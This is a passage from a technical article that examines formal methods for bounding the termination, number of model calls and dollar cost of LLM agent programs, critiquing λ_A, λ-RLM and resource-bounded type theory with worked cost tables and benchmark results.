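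The proof assumes that the program terminates, which the checker doesn't verify. If the programmer forgets the line that shortens x, the corrected program still passes the check but calls the oracle forever, with queries that never exceed 21 symbols, like an agent that keeps retrying a failed request. Hainry and colleagues suggest adding an automatic termination prover. Programmers could still compute every basic feasible functional, but the combined check would reject more programs than the checker alone.

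Danner and Royer's earlier language, ATR, limits recursion with a built-in clock, a string that grows by one symbol each time a function calls itself. The recursion ends when the clock is as long as the function's first argument. Each call can also make at most one further call to the same function. These rules guarantee that recursion terminates, and programmers can still write ordinary algorithms such as insertion sort.

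Both languages are theoretical and predate today's agents. Three recent systems apply similar ideas more directly to agents, but their proofs cover less than their general claims do.

### A loop with n turns

Liu's configuration checker is based on a formal language, λ_A, in which every loop has a limit. For example, fix₂₀ is a loop of at most 20 turns. At each turn, the body of the loop receives the current text and a version of the loop with one turn fewer. It can return an answer or pass new text to that shorter loop. After 20 turns, fix₀ returns whatever text it receives, so the run ends but may not have produced an answer.

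Liu bounds the cost of a loop of n turns at n times the cost of its most expensive call. This bound is sensible for an ordinary agent, but it needs three corrections.

The proof counts one call per turn, but a turn can include both a model call and a tool call, so a safer bound is n times the sum of the most expensive model call and the most expensive tool call. Liu's tests allow for two calls per turn in three of the five agents. Those agents made 15, 8 and 3 calls, within the predicted limits of 40, 20 and 10. They would also have stayed within the limits for one call per turn, which are 20, 10 and 5, so the tests can't show which count is right.

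**Cost per call.** In λ_A, each turn adds its tool result to the text for the next turn, so multiplying the first call's cost by the number of turns far underestimates the total. These are the input costs for 20 model calls in the running example, which starts with 2,000 tokens and adds 1,000 each time, at Claude Opus 5.5's price without caching.

| Calculation | Input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
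| 20 times the first call | 40,000 | $0.16 |
| Actual total | 230,000 | $0.92 |
| 20 times the last call | 420,000 | $1.68 |

Liu's bound is correct if the most expensive call is the last one, which has the longest context. To know that call's cost in advance, the developer needs a maximum length for every tool result and response, and λ_A doesn't impose one.

Liu's proof assumes that each turn continues the loop at most once, but the typing rules don't require this. Suppose the body runs the loop with its limit reduced by one, then does so again on the result. The body then runs once with a limit of one turn, three times with a limit of two, and 2ⁿ − 1 times with a limit of n. A limit of 20 would allow 1,048,575 runs, each of which could include a model call.

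The program still ends, but the claimed bounds of n turns and n calls don't hold for it. λ_A could prevent this by letting the body use the shorter loop only once, as ATR does. Khan's budget type in Rust applies the same restriction to money. An ordinary agent loop already continues only once per turn, so it isn't affected.

A computer has checked 42 of Liu's theorems. The list of checked results includes termination but doesn't mention the cost bound.

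### Splitting a long text

A program that reads a long text can often plan all its calls in advance. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (Roy, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this.

In Recursive Language Models, an existing method, the host stores the text outside the model's context. The model writes code to look at parts of the text and can call itself on them. It decides how to split the text, how many calls to make and when to stop, so nobody knows the number of calls beforehand.

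Roy and colleagues' system, λ-RLM, replaces the model's code with a fixed procedure:

1. If the text has at most τ tokens, send it to the model.
2. Otherwise, split it into k equal pieces and apply the same procedure to each.
3. Combine the answers with ordinary code, for example by adding up counts.

Before this starts, the model uses one call to view a short preview of the text and choose the type of task from a menu. The type determines how the program combines the answers.

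To find the number of calls, let n be the length of the text. After d rounds of splitting, there are kᵈ pieces of n/kᵈ tokens each. Splitting stops as soon as n/kᵈ is at most τ, so d is the smallest whole number for which kᵈ ≥ n/τ. The program sends each final piece to the model once, so that

number of model calls = kᵈ + 1.

For a text of one million tokens, pieces of at most 100,000 tokens and splitting by two, the rounds look like this.

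| Rounds of splitting | Pieces | Tokens per piece |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 250,000 |
| 3 | 8 | 125,000 |
| 4 | 16 | 62,500 |

The program makes 16 calls for the pieces and one to choose the task type. The 16 calls read the million tokens once, which costs $4 at Opus 5.5's input price, plus a little for the instructions in each call. An agent that read the text in ten pages and kept them all in its context would process about 5.5 million tokens.

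Splitting by ten would need only ten calls for the pieces instead of 16. Roy and colleagues' proof that splitting by two is cheapest minimises an upper bound on the cost, and that bound can be well above the actual cost. In this example, the bound allows for 20 full pieces, or $8 of input. Their planner uses a different formula. In one worked example, it splits 131,000 tokens into five pieces, and the program answers correctly with six calls for $0.17. The free-form method costs $1.12 on the same question and gives a wrong answer.

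Some tasks take more or fewer than kᵈ + 1 calls, although the paper calls that number exact. For some searches, the program discards irrelevant pieces and makes fewer calls. For summaries, it makes additional calls to the model to combine the answers. If the input is repeatedly split in two until there are 16 pieces, combining the answers in pairs could take 15 more calls, raising the total from 17 to 32. The planner can still calculate this total before the run.

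More pieces also mean more chances for a mistake. Suppose a task succeeds only if the model gets all 16 pieces right. If the model is right 99% of the time on each piece and its errors are independent, the task succeeds only about 85% of the time.

### Fixed and free-form recursion compared

Roy and colleagues tested both methods with nine open models from the Qwen3, Llama and Mistral families. The table shows averages over the nine models.

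| Task | Accuracy, free-form | Accuracy, λ-RLM | Time, free-form | Time, λ-RLM | Models that did better with free-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a fact in a long text | 26.6% | 36.8% | 141 s | 40 s | 1 |
| Classify and count entries | 40.0% | 54.4% | 198 s | 54 s | 2 |
| Find matching pairs of entries | 18.7% | 45.7% | 263 s | 43 s | 0 |
| Answer questions about code | 37.0% | 42.6% | 168 s | 61 s | 4 |

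λ-RLM was more accurate in 29 of the 36 combinations of model and task, and faster in all of them. These averages come from the results for individual models, which give a mean gain of 14.3 percentage points. The paper's own summary by task reports 19.4 points, which its detailed results don't support.

The largest gain was on matching pairs, where λ-RLM uses the model only to label the entries and ordinary code compares them, so the number of model calls doesn't grow with the number of pairs. Weak models gained the most overall, probably because they often write faulty code. Qwen3-8B, for example, improved from 13.8% to 35.7%.

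With the strongest models, the free-form method won half of the 12 comparisons, including all three on questions about code. A model that writes its own procedure can trace a function across files or reread a section, while λ-RLM has to follow its fixed plan. Newer models write better code than the ones in this study, so the accuracy advantage of the fixed procedure may now be smaller. The test of matching pairs had only 20 questions, and the test of code had only 23.

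The running times support the claim that λ-RLM is more predictable. Its slowest run took 4.3 times as long as its fastest, compared with 8.9 times for free-form recursion. Roy and colleagues also measured the number of model calls but don't report it, so it's unclear from the results how many calls the fixed procedure saved.

### Adding up costs in the types

λ-RLM's bound applies to one particular procedure. Mannucci and Thuro (2025), in *Resource-Bounded Type Theory*, aim for a method that works for many programs. Their type checker calculates a bound for each part of a program and combines these into a bound for the whole. If the result exceeds the budget, the check fails before the program runs.

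The rule for calling a function shows how this works. If the checker has found a bound b₁ for the function f and a bound b₂ for its argument a, then

bound for f(a) = b₁ + b₂ + δ,

where δ is a fixed cost for the function call itself. For a choice between two branches, the checker adds the cost of the condition and the cost of the more expensive branch, since only one of them runs.

A bound can also cover several resources, such as time, memory and depth, by adding up each one separately. Simple addition gives too high a bound for memory, because a later step can reuse memory that an earlier step has released.

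Mannucci and Thuro state that the actual cost never exceeds the calculated bound, but their rule can undercount when a program passes one function to another. For example, suppose every function call costs 1. A function f receives a helper g and calls it twice, and g makes one more call each time it runs.

| | Calculated bound | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Calling f with g as its argument | 1 | 1 |
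| The two calls to g inside f | 2 | 2 |
| The further call inside g | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 5 |

The checker counts the work inside g only once, as part of the argument, but g runs twice. If f called g a hundred times, the bound would be 102 and the actual count 201. This error would matter for agents, which often pass a tool to a general function that applies it to many documents. If the same rules covered a tool that makes a paid model call for each document, they could count one payment when there were a hundred.

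Danner and Royer avoid this mistake by separately measuring the computation needed to produce a function and the computation needed to apply it to an argument of a given size. Mannucci and Thuro haven't finished checking their proofs by computer, and a complete check would probably have revealed the problem.

The theory also leaves out several things that an agent needs:

- **Loops.** The proof covers only programs without recursion. A developer could write out a loop of 20 turns as 20 separate steps, but for a real recursive program, Mannucci and Thuro rely on a separate proof of its bound. Their example is binary search.
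- **Costs that depend on length.** Every function call has the same fixed cost, so the theory can't express that the twentieth model call costs more than the first because its context is longer.
- **Outside calls.** The language has no oracles, so a developer would have to add a rule for model and tool calls and assign each a maximum cost.

The tool that accompanies the theory estimates cost from a program's structure, for instance by counting its parts. Mannucci and Thuro state that nobody has proved a connection between these estimates and the calculated bounds.

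### What the proofs assume about outside calls

A proof about a program can't establish how an outside service behaves. To turn any of these results into a maximum bill and running time, a developer has to know that every outside call ends, has a maximum cost, and returns a result of limited length.

Liu and Hainry and colleagues assume the first of these by treating models and tools as functions that always return an answer. Roy and colleagues assume it for every model call that fits in the context window. In practice, a host needs a timeout, and the program needs a rule for handling it. If the program repeats the call, the repeat must also count towards the limit.

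An average cost does not satisfy the second assumption. Roy and colleagues' formula uses the expected length of the model's output. If the 16 calls in the example produce 200 tokens each, the output costs about 6 cents, but if each reaches a maximum of 4,000 tokens, it costs $1.28. A tool may also be an agent with its own loop. These theories would count its whole run as a single call, which has a maximum cost only if that run has a cap.

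Limiting the length of answers makes the theory of oracles much simpler. If the host cuts every answer to R symbols, L(n) is at most R for every n, even if a program sends answers back as queries. With a limit of 4,000 symbols, the doubling program's answers would stop growing at the eighth call, and its 20 answers would total 57,080 symbols instead of almost 42 million.

With all three limits in place, a developer can calculate a bound for an ordinary agent loop. Suppose the loop has at most 20 turns, each with one model call and one tool call. The first input has 2,000 tokens, each response has at most 1,000 and each tool result at most 4,000. A tool call costs at most 5 cents, and the host stops any call after two minutes.

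| Resource | Calculation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 20 × 2,000 + 190 × 5,000 tokens | 990,000 tokens, $3.96 |
| Output | 20 × 1,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens, $0.40 |
| Tool fees | 20 × $0.05 | $1.00 |
| Time for calls | 40 × 2 minutes | 80 minutes |

The run can therefore cost at most $5.36 at Opus 5.5's prices without caching, whatever the model outputs or the tools return. If the host failed to shorten one 100,000-token result in the first turn, the next 19 calls would read an extra 1.8 million tokens, and the maximum would rise by $7.30.
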